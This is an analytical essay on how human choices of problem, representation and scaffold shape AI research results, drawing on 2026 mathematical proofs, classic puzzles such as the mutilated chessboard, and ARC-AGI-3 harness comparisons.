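Even running the system on every listed problem doesn't remove selection, because a person compiled the list. On Bloom's site, "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. About a month before Aletheia's run, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's model had found published solutions to ten problems not marked as solved. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because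 they were obscure rather than difficult. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes the Erdős problems that AI solved in early 2026 as low-hanging fruit.

The study also shows that when an AI can attempt problems quickly, people have less need to judge in advance which ones it can solve. They still have to judge whether the answers are worth having, and there are many more answers to judge. Aletheia tried all 700 problems in a week, so nobody had to guess which ones it could solve. The limit was the number of people available to check the answers, and the hardest part of checking was finding out whether an answer was new and whether it addressed the right question.

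### Who chose and who steered in 2026

AI could soon solve more than the easy problems. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős posed the underlying question, one of the best-known in its field, in 1946. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called the disproof the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself.

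People chose the collection of problems that included this one, but nobody at OpenAI had singled it out for special treatment. In a passage of the announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the company says that it ran a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems to see whether such models could contribute to research. The model had no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Calculating a success rate would require the size of the collection and the results on the other problems. Even a low success rate would not make the disproof a minor result, since mathematicians had failed to find it for 80 years.

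In July, a mathematician using the model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, found the counterexample and thanked another mathematician, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, for suggesting the problem. The suggestion may have taken only one sentence, but without it Alpöge might have spent the evening on a different problem.

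In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part conditions. OpenAI released a refutation on October 26. Anthropic published its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. If those dates are right, Claude can't have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's release.

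"No human input" describes how the model found the algorithm, not who decided to look for one. Computer scientists had identified the question as important decades earlier. The decision to look was less obvious than it seems now, because many researchers had built results on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. An expert choosing ten promising problems could easily have left this one out. Human selection can therefore make a system look better, but it can also make it look worse by excluding problems it could solve.

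In a paper that followed in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, which settled a problem open for decades. The three credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra and describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, in a passage quoted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). They give the model an unusually generous share of the credit, but this too covers only the work done after somebody had settled on the problem.

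The best description of the alternatives that people and machines tried comes from OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarizes the company's account, in which the successful group of about 10,000 agents, working at the same time, solved one version of the problem in 88 hours. Different groups explored different versions, and the system fed an intermediate result on a related set of equations back into the search. Part of the selection therefore happened during the work, by running several versions and continuing with what succeeded. People dispute who first saw the promise of the version that was solved. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster has publicly questioned whether private sessions that he and Alpöge held with OpenAI's programming agent informed the company's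 work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Two attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 allow a rough comparison between light and heavy steering. In the first, in August, a person asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself for the vetting, while the people involved did little more than tell it to keep going and believe in itself. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but as a by-product it improved a bound on the share of the zeta function's zeros that obey it, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

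The second attempt succeeded in November. Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof in 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. Choosing the problem took no special insight, since the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, but Alpöge had prepared for it for years. In the announcement, which Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re: Riemann*, Alpöge describes secretly planning as a student to work on the hypothesis decades later, and trying to learn every tool that might be useful.

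Alpöge's more important choice was the approach. According to a passage reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had Claude combine two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, then guided the search to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. One of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a certain construction, was so unexpected that Alpöge thought it would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

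Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone. Alpöge's account supports the claim that the guidance was considerable, but it can't establish that the guidance was necessary. That would require running the same model on the same problem without it. The lightly steered August attempt comes closest to such a test, and its failure fits Marcus's view. But Alpöge's timeline starts with an announcement by OpenAI on October 6, two months after that attempt, so Claude in August also lacked mathematics that was available for the November attempt.

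The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the same proof to make a different argument. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that one could reasonably ask of earlier results whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He argued that this objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, over three decades, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

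Naming a problem in advance does prevent anyone from selecting it because it had been solved, and forecasters did not consider this one easy. Williams reports that expert forecasters had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving another of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven that includes Riemann, by the end of the year at 10%, and Tao had suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. But naming the problem in advance does not separate Alpöge's contribution from Claude's. The proof is strong evidence of what a leading mathematician and a leading model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model would do if nobody chose the approach.

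### An opening that physicists found

A physics result from early 2026 shows the three judgements in a case where no list of famous problems existed. The physicists study scattering amplitudes, the quantities used to predict what happens when particles collide, and this case involved gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. 4gravitons' *Hypothesis*, a post on a physics blog, describes the order of events:

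1. The physicists noticed a loophole. A calculation that many colleagues would have expected to give zero gave something else.
2. They worked out examples with more and more particles and got messy answers.
3. They suspected that one simple formula covered every case, as experience in their field had taught them to, but they couldn't find it.
4. A former amplitudes researcher at OpenAI suggested using AI. Its reasoning models found the formula and proved it.

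By step 4, people had established that there was something to explain, that a neat answer probably existed and that specialists would want it. The model still did something the physicists had failed to do. But if somebody had asked it for "an interesting result about gluons", it would have had to find the loophole first.

The blogger thought this problem somewhat more interesting than the Erdős problems AI had solved by then, and noted that people mostly attributed the difference to human involvement. That is plausible, but comparing one physics problem with a handful of obscure mathematical ones can't settle it. The unit distance disproof came a few months later from a run through a list of problems, and it was more important than most results that begin with a hand-picked question.

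### Whether machines choose well

Zhang's *Problem Learning* proposed in 2021 that machines should learn to choose problems, as they already learn representations and models. Zhang defines a solution as a mapping from a set of questions to a set of answers. For readmissions, a solution would map each discharged patient to "yes" or "no". Problem learning is the search for valid and ethical problems in a space of possible ones. A machine might find them by examining its failures, exploring its environment, or combining and generalizing problems it already has. Because a new problem has no established test, Zhang also proposes that machines learn how to evaluate answers.

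The ethical condition rules out some problems that a machine could solve, such as predicting a person's sexual orientation. Validity is easier to formalize than importance. For example, "Does this patient's record number predict readmission?" has a clear set of questions and answers, but hardly anybody would need the result.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 specialists in language processing to write project proposals and had a language model write others. Seventy-nine specialists scored the proposals without knowing which ones the model had written. They rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84 out of 10) but slightly less feasible.

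Selection affected this result too. The researchers chose seven topics in advance. For each one, the model wrote thousands of short ideas, most of them duplicates, and a program ranked the distinct ones. The specialists who wrote proposals had no comparable set of ideas to choose from. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a system that generates and filters ideas than about the quality of the model's typical idea.

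In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 specialists each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from one of the two groups. Other specialists then reviewed the resulting papers blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones, and the AI's lead disappeared. An idea can therefore look original as a proposal and still not be worth pursuing. These experiments used a 2024 model, so they are weak evidence of how well late-2026 models choose problems, but evaluating ideas by their results is still a good design.

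More recent systems choose some of their own problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that by April 2026 some could formulate a conjecture, prove it and verify the proof with minimal human intervention. AM could make conjectures but not prove them.

*An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) describes AutoMath, a publicly available program that builds a queue of open problems, picks one or more to attempt, and passes successful results on for checking. The theorem in the title gives the size at which certain patterns become unavoidable in networks where every pair of points has a link in one of two colours. AutoMath selects from questions that people have already posed, so it mainly takes over the judgement of which are solvable. It also keeps a registry of every problem it has attempted. If more developers published such a registry, readers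 would know the number of attempts, which they usually need to interpret announcements of AI successes.

Models also choose smaller problems inside a larger one. During the August attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, one copy of Claude briefed another to develop a particular idea. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* records that the second copy concluded, during a three-and-a-half-hour session, that the idea would not work. It then got a result by using the same mathematical object in a way the brief had not suggested. The copy chose this step itself, though a person had set the overall goal.

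4gravitons doubts that reasoning models will easily propose truly novel ideas, and attributes the difficulty to a gap in their training data rather than to a special human gift. Scientists rarely write down how they came to ask a question. Their papers present a finished argument and leave out the false starts, so a model trained on them sees few examples of how problems are chosen. Students learn this from mentors instead. If this explanation is right, the weakness could be temporary, because research agents do leave records of their false starts, such as Claude's 650 failed ideas in August, and developers could train later models on those records.

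## Who supplies the representation

Once people have chosen a problem, somebody has to decide how to describe it, and that choice can determine whether the solver finds a one-line answer or faces a hopeless search. The standard example is a 1946 puzzle about an 8×8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover the board exactly?

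A program might treat this as a question about placing dominoes. A domino can lie in 108 positions on this board, and there are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 31 of them. A well-designed program would abandon most of these choices early, when two dominoes overlap or a square can no longer be covered, but the search is still large and grows quickly with the size of the board.

Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. The task is therefore impossible, and the same argument works for an 800×800 board.

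In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) offered the puzzle as a challenge to theorem-proving programs and conjectured that it would be very difficult for them. The puzzle is easy to state in predicate calculus, a standard logical language, but the colouring argument doesn't readily translate into it.

He was right about one important method, resolution. A common encoding of the puzzle has a true-or-false variable for each domino position, with clauses (short either-or statements) that require a domino on every square and forbid two on the same square. Resolution combines two clauses into a new one. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". According to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026), the length of any proof that uses only resolution on the paper's encoding must grow exponentially with the size of the board, so a faster computer would soon run out of time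 as well.

Extended resolution also lets a proof define new variables. *Apply All, Prove Once* uses them to do arithmetic with remainders after division by three, and adds reusable lemmas. With fewer than a million clauses, its proofs can handle boards up to 318×318, and for large boards they are shorter than the formula that states the puzzle. The board and rules are the same as before, so the improvement comes from the added variables and lemmas.

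### Crossing the river in fewer states

Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions* (1968), took one puzzle through a whole series of descriptions. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. If cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries in any place where there are missionaries, they eat them. After stating the puzzle in words, Amarel reformulated it five times:

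1. Name each person and record where each one is. Amarel then proved that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too. The program can drop the rule about the boat and treat loading, crossing and unloading as a single move.
2. Replace the names with three numbers: missionaries on the left bank, cannibals on the left bank, and 1 or 0 for the boat. The puzzle becomes a matter of getting from (3, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 0) by subtraction and addition.
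3. Restate the search as a proof that the end can be reached from the start. This doesn't shorten the search, but it makes the next step easier to work out.
4. Use symmetry. A film of a valid schedule looks like another valid schedule when it runs backwards, so the program can search halfway and mirror the rest.
5. Draw the states as a grid, find the few critical points, and store ready-made routes between them. The program then needs at most three leaps.

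The savings are largest in bigger versions of the puzzle. With 50 missionaries, 50 cannibals and a boat for four, the number of states is as follows:

| What the program keeps track of | Number of states |
|---|---|
| The bank that each named person and the boat are on | About 2.5 × 10³⁰ |
| The three numbers | 5,202 |
| The critical points | At most 9 |

Amarel concluded from the missionaries and cannibals puzzle that the choice of representation can have "spectacular effects on problem solving efficiency". But the effect depends on the size of the puzzle. With three missionaries and three cannibals, tracking each person individually gives 128 states, and counting how many of each group are on each bank gives 32. A computer can search either set completely.

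Amarel made all five changes himself. He thought programs could take over some of this work, such as proving that a rule is redundant or exploiting a symmetry. But he wrote that very little was known about how to mechanize the choice of basic elements, such as numbers instead of people, or the choice of a picture like the grid.

In 1985 Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon reported that people's solution times also differ greatly between disguised versions of the same puzzle, even though the versions have matching states and moves. For example, noughts and crosses can be disguised as a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning trios are exactly its rows, columns and diagonals, and most people would much rather play that version.

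One reason a problem's representation affects its difficulty is that some representations demand more of the solver's memory. *Implicit Learning in Problem Solving* describes a puzzle with balls and boxes that psychologists chose partly because its disguised versions put different demands on working memory. Amarel noticed that people solved the river puzzle much more easily when it was presented as a path through a grid.

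These findings about people don't carry over directly to search programs. Disguising a problem doesn't change its number of states, so an exhaustive search takes equally long on every version, whereas switching from names to numbers helps any solver. Both kinds of change might affect a language model, because it works from the wording.

### Was there only search left to do?

If a good representation can make a problem much easier, a program that is given one may deserve little credit for solving it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this criticism of the whole field in 1991, writing that researchers did the abstraction, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search". The quotation appears in *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of Brooks's paper of the same name. Amarel's three numbers are a good example, because a person decided that the current, the weather and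 whether anyone can row didn't matter, and left them out.

Brooks wanted AI research to start from mobile robots, which have to deal with the world directly. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient. Etzioni, who much later credited machines with only the "last mile", proposed building "softbots", programs that act in real software such as operating systems and databases. These would make experiments cheaper and let researchers avoid side issues of mechanics and perception. His group's Unix softbot had already led them to study planning with incomplete information.

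The reply has held up well as an argument about where to do research, since many of today's agents work in such environments. It is weaker as an answer to the charge about abstraction. An operating system consists of files, folders and commands that people have already defined and named, so a softbot also starts with a representation that people supplied, though it has to find out which files exist and what they contain, which is more than the river-crossing program had to do.

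Brooks also underrates search with the word "little", since most of Qin and Simon's participants failed to find Kepler's law even in prepared data. And a good representation can take a long search to find. Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, writes that discovery becomes "nearly effortless" given the right representation. One of her examples is a person who found a perfect strategy for a class of games after drawing up seven representations of one simple game. The strategy came easily with the seventh, but the effort of producing the other six should be counted too.

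The computer scientist Raul Valdes-Perez saw new representations as the main human contribution to a successful partnership with a computer. In *Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them*, Valdes-Perez (1995) looked for a common pattern in discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics that he and his collaborators had published. He concluded that each involved a new representation of the task, so the computer searched a space of possibilities unlike earlier ones. The representation didn't have to be new to science and could reuse pieces from other sciences or from computing.

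This explanation differed from the one behind expert systems, which attributed a program's success to specialists' knowledge. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because it comes from only three discoveries, all successes, and the person explaining them had helped to make them.

A later essay, *Computer science research on scientific discovery* (Valdes-Perez, 1996), rejects the complaint that discovery programs rely on people to choose the relevant variables. Valdes-Perez argues that all science depends on problems that others have already solved, and that nobody dismisses the co-author of a paper for having had co-workers. This is a fair defence of the programs as contributions to science, but it is not evidence of what they could do alone.

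### The easy problem and the hard problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, divide scientific work into an "easy" and a "hard" problem. In the easy problem, scientists have already specified an input, an output and a way to compare the output with the truth. In predicting a protein's shape, for example, the input is its sequence of amino acids, the output is a three-dimensional structure, and the score is how far each part lies from its true position. Solving this took great engineering skill, but scientists knew from the start what to optimize.

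The hard problem is coming up with such a specification. Battleday and Gershman divide it into deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and deciding what existing knowledge it must be consistent with. Scientists rarely get this right the first time. James Clerk Maxwell began his work on electromagnetism by building a mechanical model of a narrow range of magnetic effects. He then repeatedly widened the range, to electric currents, static electricity and light, and changed the model to fit.

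Their best example is the discovery of oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals contained phlogiston, an inflammable substance that escaped on heating. A program called STAHLp starts with two beliefs:

- Mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston.
- Calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas.

If STAHLp substitutes the first belief into the second, the result is that calx of mercury contains itself, plus phlogiston and the gas. The program detects this contradiction, compares possible repairs and picks the one that affects the fewest other beliefs, which is to add the gas, oxygen, to the first belief, alongside mercury.

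Antoine Lavoisier had a much harder task than STAHLp, whose developers gave it two facts that they already knew mattered. Most chemists in continental Europe did not think that air could take part in chemical reactions, and they did not routinely measure it. Lavoisier had to bring air into chemistry, build equipment to measure its density, and insist that the total weight before and after a reaction should match. He also faced many conflicting observations, including evidence that some metals did not gain weight on heating.

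Battleday and Gershman find the same pattern in AI Feynman, a newer program that looks for physical laws in tables of numbers. In one test it recovers Newton's law of gravity from nine columns: two masses, six coordinates and the gravitational constant. Isaac Newton had to come up with the idea of such a constant and decide that nothing else affected the force. Like BACON's two-column table, this one already contains the quantities in the answer. The program still has more to find with nine columns than with two, so "easy" problems vary widely in difficulty.

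The objection to all these programs goes back to Chalmers, French and Hofstadter, whom Battleday and Gershman cite. The 2024 paper adds the claim that the hard problem includes finding the objective as well as the representation, and that the algorithms of the time could not do this.

One part of the hard problem is easier to automate than the other, though. Colouring the chessboard changes the representation but not the question, and anyone can check whether the resulting proof is correct. A machine can therefore try many representations and keep one that works. Lavoisier changed what counted as a chemical fact, and there was no agreed test of whether he had succeeded. Progress on changes like the chessboard colouring is therefore weak evidence of progress on changes like Lavoisier's.

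### From ordinary language to formal language

Amarel distinguished translating a verbal problem into a language a machine can use from improving that translation until the problem becomes easy. He thought a translator should aim for a basic, all-purpose language and leave the improvements to the problem solver.

AI results on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students scored out of 42 points, show how quickly the need for people to translate problems for AI systems has declined. In 2024, people translated the problems into a formal language, and Google DeepMind's systems then scored 28 points, equivalent to a silver medal. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked from the plain text and each scored 35, a gold-medal result.

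The seven-point gain can't be attributed to removing the human translation, because the models had also improved and the problems were different. To measure the translation's value, researchers would have to give one model the same problems in both forms. The comparison does show that a system no longer needs the translation to do well.

Translation can still go wrong without anybody noticing. Suppose a hospital wants the cheapest rota with at least four nurses on every shift, but the formal version requires only four nurses a day. A perfect solver will return the cheapest rota that meets the daily requirement, which can leave shifts understaffed. The solver can't detect the mistake because it has only the formal version. Faulty wording in the original problem can have the same effect, as with the 50 technically correct answers to Erdős problems that missed the intended question.

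### Agents that look for a better representation

Machines now share Amarel's second job, improving the representation. The clearest evidence comes from Green, Le Goues and Brown's *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026). They worked on SAT, the general form of 3-SAT, in which each condition in a formula can have any number of parts. People translate many other problems into SAT because good general solvers exist, but the translation hides what the original problem was about. For example, a puzzle about rooks on a chessboard becomes a list of clauses that doesn't mention rooks.

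Green and colleagues took 189 families of formulas. The formulas in each family had a common origin. For each family, they gave 80% of the formulas to a coding agent based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol and told it to write a solver for that family alone. They kept the other 20% for testing. The agent had no general internet access and at most two hours of working time. The researchers compared each new solver with whichever of four recent competition winners did best on that family's training formulas.

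The new solvers did better on 121 of the 189 families. Their scores, which include the time needed to check their answers, were about five times better on average. An average run cost $37. The team also assembled a general solver from more than a hundred earlier prototypes, and it won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition.

Many of the solvers worked by recovering the structure that the translation had hidden. About 41% reconstructed graphs and 39% circuits. In one family, each formula describes a circuit that multiplies two whole numbers to give a fixed result. The agents' solvers read off the result and factorized it with ordinary arithmetic, which improved the score by a factor of between 33 and 217. The formula for framing dependence in the first section is based on the assumption that removing human framing lowers the score, but in cases like this the score rose when a machine replaced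 the representation people had provided.

One of the families is the mutilated chessboard. Green and colleagues ran a separate agent for each of three languages in which a solver can write its proofs, so the results also show how much a format can matter:

| Solver | Held-out chessboard formulas solved (of 5) |
|---|---|
| Best earlier solver | 2 |
| Agent's solver, proofs in DPR | 1 |
| Agent's solver, proofs in DRAT | 3 |
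| Agent's solver, proofs in VeriPB | 5 |

VeriPB proofs can add inequalities, which makes the colouring argument simple arithmetic. Each of the 32 squares of one colour needs at least one domino, so there must be at least 32 dominoes, but each of the 30 squares of the other colour has room for at most one, so there can be at most 30. The successful solver recovered these two kinds of constraint from the clauses and combined them into a contradiction. Including checking time, its score was about 13,000 times better than the earlier solver's.

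Some of the difference could be luck, since there was one agent per language and five test formulas. Short proofs were also possible in the other languages. *Apply All, Prove Once* writes its compact chessboard proofs in DRAT and notes that other researchers have overcome the exponential growth with a system closely related to DPR. VeriPB seems to have made a short proof easier to find. This advantage was specific to problems like this one, since averaged across all the families, VeriPB solvers were only slightly better than DRAT ones.

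A change of format can also badly hurt a solver's score. In a family of graph-colouring formulas, one test formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered. These changes leave the underlying problem the same, but the agent had seen no formulas altered this way in that family. Its solver scored about 10,000 times worse than the earlier one. Without that formula, it scored twice as well as the earlier solver, even counting the time for checking. The factor of 10,000 exaggerates the difference in speed, because an unsolved formula counts as 1,200 seconds. Solvers in many other families handled shuffled formulas well, so shuffling is not a general obstacle.

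These solvers are brittle in much the same way as expert systems, but they usually detect problems outside their range. About 97% of them check whether a formula has the expected structure, and most quickly return "unknown" when given another family's formulas. EMYCIN behaved similarly when nobody had written a rule about inventory.

People still sorted the formulas into families, wrote the instructions, chose the proof languages and provided reliable checkers. With those checkers, a clever but wrong representation would fail visibly, as a wrong theory in chemistry rarely does. Green and colleagues also found that the agents had not invented new algorithms. The agents drew on decades of published work, much as Valdes-Perez said new representations could draw on pieces from elsewhere. The chessboard puzzle has been famous for decades, so an agent that recognizes it may not need to discover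 the counting argument. A harder test would use families of formulas whose hidden structure nobody has described in print.

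## How much depends on scaffolding

Green and colleagues set agents to write SAT solvers. The agents could test their ideas because their scaffold, which many researchers call a harness, let them run programs and read the results. A test score measures a model and its scaffold together, and the same model can score close to 0% with one scaffold and close to 100% with another.

### The parts of a coding agent

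A typical coding agent has five parts besides the model, and each contains knowledge that somebody had to supply.

| Part | What it does | Human knowledge in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Gives the model its role, rules and order of work | How programmers approach a bug: find the code, read it, change it, test it |
| Tools | Let the model search, edit and run files | Which operations the work needs, and which ones often go wrong |
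| Memory | Stores notes and retrieves them | What is worth keeping, and when to look it up |
| Control loop | Carries out the model's commands, returns the results and decides when to stop | How long to keep trying, and what to drop when the record gets too long |
| Checks | Examine the work before the agent hands it in | Which mistakes are common, and what counts as finished |

Some of this knowledge has little to do with programming. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that fixed a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent then committed the fix, saving it to the project's history as programmers normally do. The marking program checked only uncommitted changes, found none and recorded a failure. Adding a check for this before the agent finishes can raise the pass rate by over 2%.

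In other cases the language model can use the right method but doesn't do so reliably. Agents that built predictive models often tested them on their training data, which makes a predictive model look more accurate than it is. The language model could hold back some data for a fair test, but it did so consistently only when the prompt included a rule requiring it.

### Five scaffolds with the same model

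Hao and colleagues also compared five leading open-source coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real problems reported in open-source software. All five agents used GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

| | Problems solved (of 300) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best scaffold | 147 | 49% |
| Each of the other four | 102 to 119 | 34% to 40% |
| At least one of the five | 184 | 61% |
| All five | 52 | 17% |

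GPT-4o's reported score could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 49%, and with 300 problems, a 15-point difference is too large to be luck. Attributing such a score to the model alone in a headline leaves out the scaffolding, which is a large part of the explanation.

Hao and colleagues found that the best scaffold missed 37 problems that the same model solved with another scaffold, and they conclude that the scaffold causes much of what looks like a model's limit. The overlap figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because language models give different answers on different runs. Suppose a model with one fixed scaffold has a 50% chance of solving each of the 300 problems. It would solve about 150 in a single run, but across five runs it would solve about 291 at least once and only about 9 every time. Repeated runs with one scaffold can therefore also produce a large total and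 a small overlap.

To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare five runs of one scaffold with runs of five different scaffolds. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) uses a similar control for agents that improve their own scaffolds. One version of the agent keeps its scaffold unchanged throughout the run, so that the benefit of extra computing isn't mistaken for the benefit of a better scaffold.

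The five-scaffold comparison has two other limits. All five scaffolds were strong, so the results can't show how much worse GPT-4o would do with a minimal one, which a measure of framing dependence needs to show. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and newer models may depend on scaffolds more or less than it did.

### Unfamiliar games

Tests on newer models come from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few possible actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing. For each level it completes, its score is the ratio of the human number of actions to its own, squared, up to a cap. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1% on that level.

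When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation had researchers build scaffolds while working with three of the games, then tested the scaffolds on all 25 public games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A scaffold from Duke University let a model run code to search the history of its own moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on the game BP35 the model scored 0.0% with or without it.

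The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grid and play well, so its original score of 0.0% understated what it could do under good framing. The foundation also concluded that hand-built scaffolds do well on games their makers have seen but fail to carry over to others. TR87 and BP35 don't illustrate this well, because neither is among the three games the foundation names as targets. But they show that the same scaffold can make nearly all the difference in one game and none in another, so its average benefit is a poor predictor of how much it will help in the next game.

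*Schema* (2026) reports a much more consistent benefit. Its agent turns its understanding of a game into a working program, and the scaffold provides ways to certify the program, plan with it and verify moves as the agent makes them. Across four configurations, the same models' scores rose from 1.2–20.2% with the official basic scaffold to 86.1–99.2% with *Schema* on the public games. The low scores therefore did not come from an inability to understand unfamiliar environments. But people chose the approach of writing each game as a program, and it suits games with fixed, predictable rules. It might help much less with a task such as calming an angry customer.

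### General and task-specific scaffolds

To show that a scaffold can contain the whole answer, the ARC Prize Foundation released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves that people had recorded. It would work equally well with any model but would be useless on a new game. For this reason, the foundation does not put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard.

Scaffolds at the other extreme help with almost any long task, for example by letting a model keep notes. Scaffolds in between offer strategies for a whole family of tasks, such as advice on exploring grid games. In the earlier formula for human framing per task, *f* + *F*/*N*, the recorded moves are all *f*, because somebody has to record new ones for every game. A note-keeping system is nearly all *F*. The practical test is to try the scaffold on tasks its designers have never seen, which measures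 what Chollet calls developer-aware generalization.

A dispute in July 2026 concerned this distinction. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official scaffold was holding back its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarizes a long record. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

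OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but neither setting contains information about the games, and the company already used both in its products. Chollet accepted the argument, and in remarks quoted by The Decoder he approved of general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for the benchmark.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two scaffolds. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for a model released in September 2026, on games that the public can't see:

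| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard scaffold and maximum effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

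Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra was using the adapter and Sol the standard scaffold. Replacing Sol with Astra under the standard scaffold accounts for 54.9 of the 92.1 points between them, and then replacing that scaffold with the adapter accounts for the other 37.2. Making the changes in the opposite order might give a different split, so calculating Shapley values, which average over both orders, would also require Sol's score on the same games with the adapter.

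The adapter offers no advice about the games, so the 37.2 points do not measure human help with them. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and the standard scaffold takes that reasoning away. The standard scaffold is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the general scaffold in which a model normally works is a better default for measuring dependence on human framing.

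Readers also need to know which scaffold produced a score. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the scaffold, and Claude Fable 5.2's is 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 81.2% with the standard scaffold.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Astra's results suggest that more reasoning can partly make up for a poor scaffold. The gap between the two scaffolds falls from 80.5 points at low effort to 35.9 at maximum effort.

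The trend between models is harder to interpret. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapter, a gap of about 30 points. That is smaller than GPT-6 Astra's gap, but once a model scores nearly 100% with the better scaffold, any improvement with the worse one must narrow the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was only 25 points, on the easier public games, because it did not do very well with either scaffold. The gap can grow and then shrink as models improve, even if nothing else changes, because weak models can't make much use of a scaffold and strong ones already score close to the maximum. Gemini 4 Argon, at 49.8% and 97.5%, had a gap of nearly 48 points.

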